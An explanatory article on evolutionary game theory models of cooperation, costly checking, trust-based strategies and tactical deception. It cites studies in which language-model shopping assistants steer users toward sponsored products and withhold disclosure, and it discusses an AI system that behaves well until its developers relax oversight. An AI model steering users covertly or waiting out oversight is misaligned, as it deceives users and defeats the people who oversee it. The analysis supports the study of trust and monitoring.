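# Deception, hidden behaviour and cooperation in evolutionary game theory

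## How populations learn to cooperate, and what an agent can hide

Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which many agents play the same game and strategies with higher payoffs become more common. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it to biology in the 1970s, treating payoff as reproductive success. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) points out that the theory can also describe cultural change, in which people copy whoever is doing well. Agents don't need to reason about each other in either case, and the theory has become a standard way to study how cooperation survives when cheating brings a higher payoff. In most of its models, each player can see what the others did without losing any payoff. Whether cooperation can last is a harder question when agents can hide what they do or what they are disposed to do.

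An online shopping assistant can have instructions, hidden from the customer, to favour the books that earn the shop more. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 2,012 regular eBook readers, who each chose a real book to receive. The experimenters had randomly chosen a fifth of the catalogue to be sponsored. Among readers who used an ordinary search page with sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% picked one, about what chance would give. Among those whose chat assistant had instructions to push sponsored titles, 61.2% picked one and only 22.3% reported noticing any bias. Because the sponsorship was random, the experiment shows that the assistant steered readers, not that it harmed them. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring harm. In that study, 23 language models had a choice between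 a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, and 18 of them recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

There are four competing views on the general question. The first is that occasional checking is enough, because an agent that watches a new partner closely and later only samples its conduct can catch most cheats with little effort. The second is that cooperation breeds the deceivers who undermine it, since a hidden defector gains most in a population of trusting partners. The third is that deceivers and cooperators can coexist, either in a steady mixture or in a continuing cycle. The fourth is that cooperation lasts where agents can tell what a partner is disposed to do before they deal with it.

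### The donation game

All four start from the donation form of the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players can cooperate, which gives the other a benefit b at a smaller cost c to themselves, or defect, which gives nothing. If b = 2 and c = 1, two cooperators earn b − c = 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Whatever the partner does, a player saves c by defecting, so defection is the better choice in a single meeting, even though both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. The general prisoner's dilemma requires only that the four payoffs be ranked in the same order. In the donation form, defecting also saves the same amount against every partner, which keeps the algebra below short.

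When the game is repeated, players can respond to a defection in later rounds. Tit-for-tat, which won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Over r rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn r(b − c) each, while a constant defector who meets one of them earns b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat therefore earns more than constant defection against a tit-for-tat partner when r(b − c) > b. For b = 2 and c = 1, this means any match longer than two rounds. If the match has no fixed length and each round is followed by another with probability w, the condition becomes w > c/b.

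A player can reward cooperation and respond to defection only if it knows whether the other player cooperated or defected. For that reason, Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, used the game to study software whose workings a user cannot inspect. In their interpretation, a sales agent cooperates when it offers products that match what the customer told it, and defects when it tries to sell her something more expensive. The customer cooperates by continuing to use the agent and defects by asking for a human adviser.

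The donation game only loosely fits a shopper and a shop, because it gives both players the same options and stakes, while theirs differ. Models of the trust game, such as *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020), give each role its own set of strategies and use the same analytical tools. The mismatch therefore limits how well the donation game's numbers apply to shops more than it limits the method.

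### How strategies spread

For a very large population the usual tool is the replicator equation:

dx/dt = x (π − π̄)

Here x is the share of agents who use a strategy, π is that strategy's average payoff against the present population, and π̄ is the average payoff across the whole population. A strategy's share grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. In the single-meeting donation game, cooperators always earn c less than defectors, so their share follows dx/dt = −cx(1 − x). With c = 1, a population that starts with 99% cooperators is half defectors by time 4.6 and 99% defectors by time 9.2, and its average payoff falls throughout.

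With 50 rounds and tit-for-tat in place of simple cooperation, the same equation gives a threshold of about 2% of the population. Tit-for-tat players above that share earn more than constant defectors and take over. If there are fewer, they meet each other too rarely and die out. Real populations are finite, so luck can carry a rare strategy across such a threshold, even though the equation implies that a single tit-for-tat player could never spread among defectors.

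Finite models therefore follow individual acts of copying. Under the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a formula in physics, one agent looks at another chosen at random and adopts that agent's strategy with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(π′ − π)])

where π is its own payoff and π′ the other's. The number β, the intensity of selection, sets how much the difference matters. At β = 0 the agent tosses a coin. At β = 0.1, the default of Han and colleagues, it copies someone who earns a full point more 52.5% of the time, and at β = 10 it does so almost without fail. Agents sometimes copy a worse strategy, and that is where the luck comes in. The older Moran process instead picks agents to reproduce in proportion to their fitness, whereas the Fermi rule, as *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) notes, compares two payoffs directly and lets an agent keep what it has.

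Copying alone always ends in uniformity, since a strategy that nobody uses has nobody left to copy it from. What matters next is fixation: the chance that a strategy brought in by one newcomer takes over all N agents. Traulsen and Hauert derive it as

ρ = 1 / [1 + g(1) + g(1)g(2) + … + g(1)g(2)···g(N − 1)]

where g(j) is the chance that the newcomers' number drops from j by one, divided by the chance that it rises by one. Under the Fermi rule g(j) is simply exp[−β × lead], the lead being how much more the newcomers earn than the residents when there are j of them. If the two strategies pay the same, every g equals 1 and ρ is 1/N. That is the yardstick: a newcomer with a better chance than 1/N has selection on its side. If the lead is some constant v, the sum collapses to

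ρ = (1 − e^(−βv)) / (1 − e^(−βvN))

When agents occasionally try a strategy at random, the population stays in one uniform state until a new strategy happens to take over, then stays in the next. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) proved in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* that when such experiments are rare, one can ignore the mixed states and follow only these jumps. With two strategies that are equally likely to appear, the long-run share of time in "everyone plays A" is ρ(A into B) divided by the sum of ρ(A into B) and ρ(B into A). With more strategies, one writes the chances of every jump into a matrix M and solves λ = λM. The solution λ, called the stationary distribution, lists the share of time the population spends in each uniform state. According to *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025), which uses the same method, the approximation holds well beyond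 vanishingly rare experiments.

A strategy's long-run share depends partly on which experiments agents tend to make, so it isn't a pure measure of merit. In an example from Fudenberg and Imhof with three strategies and ten agents, the population plays one strategy 6.1% of the time. If that strategy's users become a hundred times less likely to experiment, with every payoff unchanged, its share rises to 86.7%.

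### Actions, dispositions and records

An agent can hide its action. A shopper sees which book the assistant recommended, but not whether another title would have suited her better. This kind of hiding undermines tit-for-tat, because a player who cannot tell what its partner just did has nothing to copy. In Han and colleagues' model, a player can find out whether its partner really cooperated at a cost of ε per round, which covers remembering and deciding as well as checking. In a corner shop ε is small, because the buyer can count the change and inspect the fruit. It is larger when buyer and seller are far apart, and larger still when the seller is a program that explains its actions poorly or was built to withhold information.

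An agent can also hide its disposition, meaning its goals or what it would do in situations that have not yet come up. The shop's commission arrangements are an example. Seeing every past action is not enough to reveal a disposition, because an assistant that gives sound advice on cheap paperbacks may still steer customers when the books are expensive.

An agent can also hide its record, meaning how it has treated others. A shopper who buys a book can judge it by reading it, but she still does not know how the seller treated the last thousand customers. Where records stay hidden, reputations cannot form, so agents cannot practise indirect reciprocity, which is helping those who are known to have helped others.

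Revealing one of these can leave the others hidden. If the commission schedule were published, users would know the assistant's motive, but each recommendation would be as hard to judge as before. A public log of past recommendations would show the assistant's record, but not what it will do when a more generous sponsor arrives.

Opacity is a lack of information that can arise without anyone arranging it, and it is not in itself deception. A route planner is opaque to a driver who cannot see the traffic data or the algorithm, but it may be entirely honest. Deception is behaviour that benefits the deceiver by making another agent mistake a defector for a cooperator, or a falsehood for the truth. It does not require a lie, and the definition leaves out intention so that it can cover bacteria and computer programs as well as people.

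*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that steers the user only through its choice of questions. It asks about the one attribute on which the sponsored product excels, and the user answers truthfully. A recommender that does not know about the sponsorship then uses her answer to suggest a product she would not have chosen if it had known her other preferences. Every statement in the exchange is true, but if she believes the questions serve her, a defector has passed for a cooperator and the definition applies. The work is a synthetic test with no real shoppers, and it includes cases in which the sponsored product really is the best one. In those cases the same questions do her no harm, and the definition does not apply.

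Wu and colleagues make a similar distinction using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation. A false claim about a flight breaks the maxim of quality, while silence about a sponsorship breaks the maxim of quantity. The models they tested rarely lied about flights but often stayed silent about sponsorship. 89% of the time, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose that a recommendation was sponsored. A test that counted only false statements would have missed most of this conduct.

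An agent can steer people without hiding it. When Salvi and colleagues warned readers in advance and put a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books, 55.5% still chose one, not a statistically significant drop from 61.2%. (Those who think deceivers and cooperators can coexist disagree about whether deception that everyone expects still deceives.) When the assistant was told to conceal its purpose, fewer readers noticed any bias (14.6% against 22.3%), but only 40.7% chose a sponsored book, about a third below the 61.2%. Models of deception represent such a loss as d, the cost of deceiving, and much depends on how large it is relative to ε, the cost of checking.

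### What happens when vigilance costs something

Putting numbers on the checking cost reveals a weakness in tit-for-tat that has little to do with clever deceivers. As before, b = 2, c = 1 and the game lasts 50 rounds, and each tit-for-tat player pays ε = 0.25 a round to see what its partner did. These are also the default values of Han and colleagues. The average earnings per round are then:

| Strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a constant defector |
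|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.27 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Constant defector | 0.04 | 2 | 0 |

Checking each other's moves lowers the payoff of two tit-for-tat players from 1 to 0.75 a round each. That is still far more than a constant defector earns against them, which is 0.04, its single gain of 2 spread over 50 rounds. But an unconditional cooperator who arrives among them earns 1, because it gets the same cooperation without checking. Nobody in that population defects, so checking finds nothing, and agents who copy more successful players stop doing it.

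A blind cooperator earns exactly ε more than a tit-for-tat player in any mixture of the two, so the short formula for fixation applies. With 100 agents and β = 0.1, one blind cooperator among tit-for-tat players takes over with probability 0.027, nearly three times the neutral chance of 0.01. Without the checking cost, the two strategies would earn the same and the replacement would happen only by drift. Once everyone cooperates blindly, a single constant defector earns 2 a round while the others earn about 1, and it takes over with probability 0.097. The return to cooperation is slower. A tit-for-tat player among defectors takes over with probability 0.011, barely above the neutral chance, because with the checking cost tit-for-tat needs 29 of the 100 agents before it earns more than defection, compared with four without it.

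The population therefore cycles from tit-for-tat to blind cooperation to defection and back to tit-for-tat, and it spends the most time in the state it is least likely to leave. Solving λ = λM for these three strategies gives 67% of the time in universal defection, 26% in tit-for-tat and 7% in blind cooperation. Removing the deduction ε, a quarter of a point per round, while keeping everything else the same raises tit-for-tat to 67% and lowers defection to 27%.

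Defectors alone do not cause this. In a model with only tit-for-tat and constant defection, tit-for-tat still prevails 89% of the time, even though its checks lower its payoff. When blind cooperators are present, they displace tit-for-tat, and defectors exploit them because they don't check.

Before opaque machines became a concern, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found this cycle in finite populations playing the same three strategies. They also showed that the time average can be concentrated entirely on tit-for-tat, although constant defection is the game's only strict equilibrium. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, explained why the cycles persist. Under some conditions an infinite population would spiral in to a fixed mixture of strategies, but chance events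 in a finite population keep pushing it away from that mixture, which produces fairly regular oscillations. Their model lowers a tit-for-tat player's payoff once per match, for remembering the partner's last move. Han and colleagues lower it every round and also count the effort of finding out what the move was, and opacity increases this effort.

All these figures assume that checks are always accurate and that nobody defects by accident. Mistakes would hurt tit-for-tat further, since one slip can lock two such players into alternating retaliation. The figures also assume that tit-for-tat checks its partner every round, so it still gives up ε in the fiftieth round with a partner who has cooperated 49 times. Trust-based strategies reduce this loss by checking a proven partner only now and then.

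## The view that occasional checking is enough

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann described trust as a shortcut that spares people from working out everything a partner might do. Han and colleagues turned this idea into a strategy for the repeated donation game. They say an agent trusts its partner when it stops checking every move and checks only occasionally. They expect people to rely on trust more with opaque machines, because these are harder to check, and they argue that trust can sustain cooperation where tit-for-tat fails to.

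This definition keeps trust separate from cooperation. In the trust game, an economic experiment, one player sends money to a stranger who may return some of it. Researchers usually treat the amount sent as a measure of trust. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that this measure confuses cooperation with one of its causes. A shopper who follows an assistant's advice but first looks up every product elsewhere is cooperating without trusting. Counting her checks measures how far she trusts the assistant, and the same method works for a computer program whose inner states nobody can read.

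### The trusting cooperator and the deceiver

Han and colleagues add two strategies to three existing ones: unconditional cooperation, constant defection and tit-for-tat. One of them, the trust-based cooperator (TUC), begins as a tit-for-tat player and checks every round. It tracks how many more times its partner has cooperated than defected. When this lead reaches a threshold θ, TUC begins to cooperate unconditionally and checks each round only with probability p. If a check reveals a defection, TUC returns to tit-for-tat for the rest of the match.

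The trust-based defector (TUD) exploits this. It cooperates and checks until it reaches the same threshold, then defects in every remaining round. An assistant playing TUD would give a customer sound advice on her first three purchases, then steer her from the fourth onward.

The default settings are those used for tit-for-tat (b = 2, c = 1, ε = 0.25, 50 rounds, 100 agents and β = 0.1), plus θ = 3 and p = 0.25. Each row of the table gives what a strategy earns per round against each possible partner.

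| Strategy | Unconditional cooperator | Constant defector | Tit-for-tat | TUC | TUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −0.88 |
| Constant defector | 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.75 | −0.27 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.21 |
| TUC | 0.93 | −0.27 | 0.93 | 0.93 | −0.25 |
| TUD | 1.93 | −0.27 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Two TUC players earn 0.93 each per round, while two tit-for-tat players earn 0.75. Both pairs cooperate throughout, so the difference comes entirely from how often they check, since each check lowers a player's payoff. A TUC player checks three times at the start and about 12 times over the remaining 47 rounds, while a tit-for-tat player checks 50 times.

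The match between TUC and TUD is the hard case for trust. Its length in deceived rounds depends on how soon a check exposes the deceiver. If A is the average number of rounds in which TUD defects while TUC still cooperates, then

A = [1 − (1 − p)^(r − θ)] / p

With p = 0.25 and 47 rounds left after the threshold, A is 4. TUC's average payoff per round is then

π(TUC against TUD) = [θ(b − c − ε) − cA − ε(r − θ − A)] / r

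The first term covers the opening three rounds, in which both players cooperate and check, earning 0.75 each time. The second covers the four rounds of misplaced trust, in which TUC loses c = 1 a round and gets nothing back. The third covers the 43 rounds after TUC discovers the deception, in which both players defect and TUC, back to playing tit-for-tat, still loses 0.25 a round by checking. The result is (2.25 − 4 − 10.75)/50 = −0.25. The formula leaves out the check that exposes the deceiver, which would lower the result by 0.005. TUC therefore loses far more by checking a partner it already knows to be a defector than it lost to the deception.

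For the deceiver,

π(TUD against TUC) = [θ(b − c − ε) + bA] / r

which is (2.25 + 8)/50, or about 0.21. A lone TUD player in a population of trusters therefore earns 0.21 a round while the trusters around it earn 0.93, and it cannot invade.

### The minimum checking rate

TUD and TUC earn the same in the first θ rounds against a truster, so only the rounds after the threshold matter. TUD cannot invade as long as

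bA < (r − θ)(b − c − pε)

The left side is the payoff a deceiver collects before its partner finds out, and the right side is the payoff a truster collects from another truster over the same 47 rounds. With the default settings, the two sides are 8 and 44. Deceiving a cooperator yields twice as much per round as cooperating with one, so the deceiver must go unnoticed for about half the remaining match to earn more than the truster.

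Deception becomes profitable when p falls below roughly 0.035, or one check in every 29 rounds. This is the strongest point in favour of trust, because with b = 2 and 50 rounds, an agent can drop more than nine-tenths of its checks and still make deception unprofitable. The minimum checking rate falls sharply as the relationship gets longer, from about 10% for 20 rounds to 1.7% for 100. It rises when cooperation is worth less. If b is 1.2 instead of 2, mutual cooperation yields only 0.2 a round, a successful deception yields 1.2, and the minimum is about 16%.

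In a finite population, a checking rate just above the minimum gives little protection. When trusters check with probability p = 0.04, a lone TUD player earns 0.90 and the trusters earn 0.98, a gap small enough that TUD can still spread by chance. Trusters lose payoff each time they meet a TUD player, so TUD players earn more than trusters once they number 11 of the 100 agents, compared with 71 at p = 0.25. The probability that a single TUD player takes over a TUC population is 0.016 at p = 0.04, above the neutral level of 0.01, and 0.0013 at p = 0.25. It falls to the neutral level only when trusters check about 5.3% of the time.

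### What happens when all five strategies compete

The larger threat to trusters is the unconditional cooperator, which also displaced tit-for-tat. But trust removes most of the reward for never checking, since an unconditional cooperator earns only 0.07 more per round than TUC, compared with 0.25 more than tit-for-tat. Its chance of taking over also falls, from 0.027 against tit-for-tat to 0.014 against TUC.

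Solving λ = λM for all five strategies at the default settings shows that the population spends 40% of its time in TUC, 27% in constant defection, 17% in TUD, 12% in tit-for-tat and about 5% in unconditional cooperation. The three cooperative strategies together account for 57% of the time, compared with 33% for cooperative strategies when only the original three strategies were included. Han and colleagues point out that random copying would give 60% with five strategies and 67% with three, so the comparison isn't biased towards trust.

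In the simulations, TUC is the most common strategy for checking costs from zero to about 0.3. When checking is free, tit-for-tat does as well as TUC, and the population spends most of its time in one or the other. As the cost rises, tit-for-tat quickly becomes rare, and TUC at first becomes more common. When the cost is high, constant defection is the most common strategy, because even three opening checks and an occasional later one cost too much. The population cooperates more with the trust-based strategies than without them, even when a check costs nearly as much as cooperating.

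Longer relationships favour trust. When Han and colleagues increased the number of rounds from 20 to 50 and then to 100, TUC became more common, and it was the most common strategy over a wider range of stakes. The opening checks and occasional losses to deceivers matter less when there are more rounds of cooperation to make up for them.

They represent the stakes by a factor γ that multiplies b and c but not the checking cost. At γ = 0.1, two tit-for-tat players would gain 0.1 a round from cooperating but lose 0.25 to checking, so constant defection prevails. TUC does best at medium stakes. With 20-round matches and γ = 1,000, it almost disappears, and TUD is by far the most common strategy. Han and colleagues' explanation is that a single successful betrayal becomes so valuable that reciprocity cannot make up for it in a short match.

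The payoffs suggest a somewhat different mechanism. Even at γ = 1,000, a TUD player among trusters earns less than they do, the equivalent of about 8 points after the threshold compared with their 17. Raising γ instead makes a population of deceivers harder to displace once it has formed. Trusters still give way to unconditional cooperators now and then, because that step depends on the checking cost, which γ does not affect, and deceivers or constant defectors then take over almost at once. To displace them, a newcomer must survive while earning less than they do, and agents almost never copy a lower earner when payoffs are a thousand times larger. A lone tit-for-tat player takes over a TUD population about 12% of the time if matches last 100 rounds, but less than once in a hundred million times if they last 20. The high-stakes result therefore depends partly on the near-perfect copying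 of higher earners that large payoffs produce in this model, so it is weak evidence about how people would behave in a multi-million-dollar transaction.

Han and colleagues also varied the checking probability p. They measured trustfulness as 1/p, which is roughly the number of rounds between checks. They found that TUC does best at an intermediate level of trustfulness, except when checking is free. Checking more often than this wastes payoff on cooperative partners, while checking less often lets deceivers exploit TUC players for longer. When TUC is too trustful, tit-for-tat prevails at low checking costs, TUD at intermediate costs and constant defection at high costs.

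With p = 0.02 and the other settings unchanged, TUC's share falls from 40% to 15% and TUD's rises from 17% to 38%. The population then spends about a third of its time in cooperative strategies, no better than if nobody could trust.

Trust lowers cooperation when checking takes little effort and trusting players rarely do it. At ε = 0 and p = 0.02, adding TUC and TUD reduces the time spent in cooperative strategies from 73% to 64%. Skipping checks saves nothing in this case, so TUC earns exactly as much as tit-for-tat among cooperators and can spread by luck. Where TUC spreads, TUD can invade. A population that stayed with tit-for-tat would have avoided this. Under this model, it is therefore better to make an easy check, such as reading the price on a receipt, every time.

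### Milder games and honest mistakes

Perret and colleagues extended the analysis to games with weaker temptations than the donation game. They fixed the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1 and for mutual defection at 0, and varied T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector. The donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 has T = 2 and S = −1.

In the snowdrift game, T is above 1 and S is positive. Two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift would each rather the other shovelled, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. In the stag hunt, T is below 1 and S is negative. Each of two hunters does best when both hunt the stag, but one who hunts it alone goes hungry.

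TUC is common in all three games over a wide range of checking costs. It increases cooperation substantially mainly when the temptation to defect, T, is high, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, it barely increases cooperation when nobody makes mistakes. Conditional strategies help cooperation get started there, but once most agents cooperate, no one gains by defecting, so unconditional cooperators, who don't check, can take over. Lowering the cost of checking would therefore help less in coordination problems than in situations with a strong temptation to cheat.

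Perret and colleagues then let agents make mistakes: in each round, there is a small probability that an agent does the opposite of what its strategy prescribes. A tit-for-tat player would retaliate, but a TUC player that has come to trust its partner misses the mistake if it doesn't check that round. At p = 0.25, it misses three mistakes in four. Checking less often therefore saves money and also makes an agent less likely to punish accidents.

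Mistakes make TUC less common and constant defection more common, but they harm tit-for-tat more than TUC. In the prisoner's dilemma, adding trust-based strategies increases cooperation most at error rates of about 2 to 3%, or one to one and a half mistakes per player in a 50-round match. In all three games, trust is at least as helpful at error rates of up to 10% as it is without errors. When players make mistakes, trust also raises cooperation in the stag hunt.

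The best checking rate depends on the game's payoffs. Lowering p from 0.25 to 0.04 increased cooperation in the snowdrift game and the stag hunt but reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, TUD gains nothing by betraying a cooperator, so checks mainly reduce the checker's payoff and uncover accidents. In a snowdrift game, a deceiver profits, but the partner it exploits still earns something. In the prisoner's dilemma, p = 0.04 is barely above the minimum of 0.035, and a small cluster of deceivers is enough to turn the population away from cooperation. An agent that does not know which game it is playing therefore cannot tell whether checking every 25 rounds is often enough.

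### Which assumptions help trust and which count against it

Several of the model's assumptions make trust look weaker than it could be. TUC keeps checking a partner that has already betrayed it, so it loses 0.27 a round against a constant defector. If it defected for the rest of the match after its partner's first defection, it would check once instead of 50 times and lose only 0.025 a round. TUC agents would then need to number 4 in the population of 100, instead of 25, to earn more than constant defectors. Such an agent could not forgive a mistake, but in the version of the model without mistakes it would make trust much easier to establish.

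The payoff formulas also use a fixed length of 50 rounds for every match, although Han and colleagues describe matches that end at random. If each round led to another with probability 0.98, the average length would still be 50, but some matches would run much longer, and cooperators would gain most from those. The minimum checking rate would fall from 3.5% to about 2%.

TUD is also assumed to know θ, so it defects as soon as its partner relaxes. Han and colleagues call this the worst case for trust. They suggest that a real deceiver would have to spend something to learn when its partner stops checking, as a seller does when it studies its customers. That expense would count towards the cost of deceiving, d, which is zero in the model apart from the checks TUD makes in the opening rounds.

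The assumption may matter less than they suggest, because a deceiver that doesn't know θ can wait longer before defecting. Suppose trusters check 2% of the time and TUD cooperates for ten rounds instead of three before it defects. It then earns 1.26 a round against them instead of 1.27, still well above the 0.98 they earn with each other. Defecting too early would reduce its payoff more, since a partner that is still checking every round responds at once. Keeping θ secret therefore mainly delays deception. The same reasoning applies to the AI system that Perret and colleagues compare to TUD, which behaves well until its developers relax their oversight. Concealing when oversight will relax offers little protection if the system can wait.

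In both versions of the model, lost trust never returns. This hurts cooperation when agents make mistakes, because two well-meaning partners go back to checking every round after one of them notices a single slip. But it also denies deceivers a second chance. Perret and colleagues expect that deceivers who exploited forgiveness would not necessarily do well, since each new betrayal would require another long spell of good behaviour. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models a game between users and AI developers in which trust can recover after a new run of good conduct.

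The model also makes trust look stronger than it is by assuming that checks are always accurate. If a check missed half of all defections, trusters would need to check about twice as often, roughly 7% of the time, to keep deceivers from invading. Even this figure assumes that trusters detect every defection after first catching the partner. Leaving out errors is a serious gap when the partner is opaque, meaning that its good conduct is hard to tell from bad. The model represents that difficulty only as a payoff deduction for each check.

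The assumption that helps trust most is that p is fixed. Han and colleagues tried values of θ from 3 to 10 and intensities of selection from 0.05 to 1 and found much the same pattern, although strong selection confined trust to low checking costs. But all the trusters in a population always used the same p, so none could copy another who checked less often. If they could, a truster with p = 0.02 would earn 0.98 a round among trusters with p = 0.25, who earn 0.93. It would take over with probability 0.013, a little above the neutral chance. A TUD player would then take over the population with p = 0.02 with probability 0.039, thirty times its chance against the population with p = 0.25.

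Selection would, however, favour more checking wherever deceivers became common, because against TUD the careless truster loses 0.65 a round and the careful one 0.25. These simulations do not show whether p would settle at a safe level or keep swinging between careless and careful. Perret and colleagues suggest letting θ and p evolve in future work. They also cite an experiment in which people who had to pay to monitor a partner did so less in later rounds. This is consistent with trust, but it does not show that they kept checking often enough.

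The same problem arises among players who reason about their own interests instead of copying others. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2008), in *The folk theorem for repeated games with observation costs*, studied players who can pay to see exactly what the others did. Familiar strategies that punish any defection fail in this setting, because players who already expect cooperation have no reason to pay for a check that would only confirm it. Miyagawa and colleagues proved that, in a broad class of games, sufficiently patient players can still sustain cooperation with more elaborate strategies, however much observation costs. The difficulty returns when rounds are short and each is worth much less than a check. Lehrer and Solan (2018), in *High frequency repeated games with costly monitoring*, found that players in such games can typically sustain only some of the outcomes the game would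 otherwise allow. Costly checking therefore need not rule out cooperation, but these results rely on strategies that give each player a reason to keep checking. TUC players have no such reason, and check a quarter of the time because the strategy's designers set that rate.

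## The view that cooperation breeds deceivers who undermine it

Cheats gain nothing by hiding when cooperators help everyone. The usual remedy for cheating is to refuse help to known cheats, but this favours deception, because a cheat who escapes notice gets help that open cheats don't. McNally and Jackson (2013) modelled this argument in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* and tested one of the model's predictions on records of primate behaviour.

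### Cooperators, deceivers and honest defectors

In the model, a very large population plays a repeated donation game with three strategies. Conditional cooperators try to help only other cooperators. Honest defectors never help and don't hide it. Tactical deceivers never help either, but they conceal this, for instance by waiting until nobody is watching or by lying about their past. Concealment reduces their payoff by d per round.

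Cooperators make two kinds of error. They help a known defector with probability s, and they fail to see through a deceiver with probability q. A deceiver therefore gets help with probability q + s − qs, because either its hiding works or the cooperator sees through it and helps anyway. If x, y and z are the shares of cooperators, deceivers and honest defectors, the average payoffs per round are:

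π(cooperator) = (b − c)x − c(q + s − qs)y − csz

π(deceiver) = b(q + s − qs)x − d

π(honest defector) = bsx

Both kinds of defector gain only from cooperators, and the deceiver loses d whether or not there is anyone to deceive. Where nobody cooperates, a deceiver earns −d and an honest defector earns 0, so deceivers cannot spread there.

In a population of cooperators, a rare deceiver spreads if

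b(q + s − qs) − d > b − c

which is the same as c − d > b(1 − q)(1 − s). The left side of this second version is what a deceiver saves by hiding instead of helping. The right side is the help it loses when cooperators see through it and refuse.

McNally and Jackson used b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2. Cooperators then earn 1 each when they meet one another, and an honest defector who joins them earns only 0.3, so honest defection does not spread. If hiding works 80% of the time, a deceiver gets help in 84% of its meetings and earns 1.26 − d, so it can invade when d is below 0.26.

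Suppose d is 0.1. Deceivers earn more than cooperators in every mixture of the two, so they spread until no cooperators are left. Each deceiver then earns −0.1, because hiding lowers its payoff by 0.1 and there is nobody left to deceive. Honest defectors don't hide, so they earn 0 and take over. Cooperators earn more than honest defectors only when they make up more than 12.5% of the population, so cooperation does not recover on its own.

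A commentary in The Conversation at the time called the paper's main conclusion "awfully obvious". It is less obvious that the deceivers would disappear too. In this version of the model, they destroy a population that could have kept out open cheats, and open cheats then replace the deceivers.

If hiding works only half the time, deceivers cannot invade. Even when hiding costs nothing, they get help in 60% of their meetings and earn 0.9, while cooperators earn 1. With these payoffs, hiding has to work more than 58% of the time for deceivers to invade. But if deceivers already make up over half the population, they earn more than cooperators at q = 0.5 and d = 0.1.

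Deceivers in Han and colleagues' trust-based model also had to succeed about half the time, but at the default checking rate they fell far short, because a single discovery exposed them for the rest of the match. McNally and Jackson don't specify how cooperators recognise defectors, so q can take any value. The two models therefore require roughly the same success rate for deception but differ in how often it succeeds. A seller who depends on regular customers is close to Han and colleagues' model, while one who can find a new customer after each exposure is closer to McNally and Jackson's, with a high q.

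### When deceivers become easier to spot

With a fixed q, deceivers either fail to invade or are soon replaced by honest defectors. To explain how deception could persist, McNally and Jackson assumed that cooperators get better at detecting it as they encounter more of it, and set q = 1 − y. Deception then works almost every time when deceivers are rare, and its success rate falls to almost zero as they approach the whole population.

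When there are no honest defectors, q equals the cooperators' share x. Cooperators and deceivers earn the same when

(1 − s) y [b − (b − c)y] = c − d

With d = 0.1, this holds at y = 0.5, so the population settles at half cooperators and half deceivers. If either type falls below half, it earns more than the other and its share recovers.

The average payoff at this point is 0.35, compared with 1 before the deceivers arrived. Cooperators always help each other and help deceivers 60% of the time, so they help in 80% of their meetings. Since they are half the population, only 40% of all moves are helpful, and each adds b − c = 1 to the total. That gives an average of 0.40 per agent, which the cost of hiding reduces by 0.05. Deceivers end up earning no more than cooperators, and both earn about a third of what everyone earned before.

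Honest defectors stay out of this mixture as long as

b(1 − s)x² > d

The left side is the extra help a deceiver gets by hiding, and the right side is the cost of hiding. When half the population cooperates, the two sides are 0.3 and 0.1, and an honest defector would earn only 0.15. The condition would fail if cooperators made up less than 29% of the population at the balance point.

The cost of deceiving strongly affects the result. In the table, b, c and s are unchanged, and each population starts with cooperators and a few deceivers.

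| Cost of deceiving d | Hiding always works 80% of the time | Hiding fails more often as deceivers multiply | Average payoff in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Cooperation collapses | Cooperation collapses | 0 |
| 0.1 | Cooperation collapses | 50% cooperators | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | Cooperation collapses | 68% cooperators | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | Deceivers cannot invade | 81% cooperators | 0.73 |

There is no balance when d is below 0.05. Deceivers replace all the cooperators even though detection keeps improving. Honest defectors then replace the deceivers, so such a low d is bad for deceivers too.

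At d = 0.3, learned detection does worse than a fixed rate. Cooperators who detect a fixed 20% of deceivers keep them out, but those who learn from experience have no defence against the first ones. Learning can prevent a collapse in cooperation, but some deceivers will invade whenever hiding reduces their payoff less than helping would.

McNally and Jackson also give a condition for cooperators to return to a population of only deceivers. Their payoffs imply that d must be greater than cs, which is 0.1 here, although the published inequality is reversed.

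### The evidence from 24 primate species

If deceivers and cooperators can coexist, each new form of cooperation should give deceivers another opportunity. McNally and Jackson therefore predicted that primate species with more forms of cooperation would deceive more often.

They took their records of deception from a catalogue that Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten had compiled by surveying primate researchers, and added later cases from the literature. The catalogue covers tactical deception, in which an animal benefits by using a normal behaviour in a way that another is likely to misread. *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* describes a classic example, in which a young baboon gave distress calls near adults that had attractive food, although nobody had attacked it.

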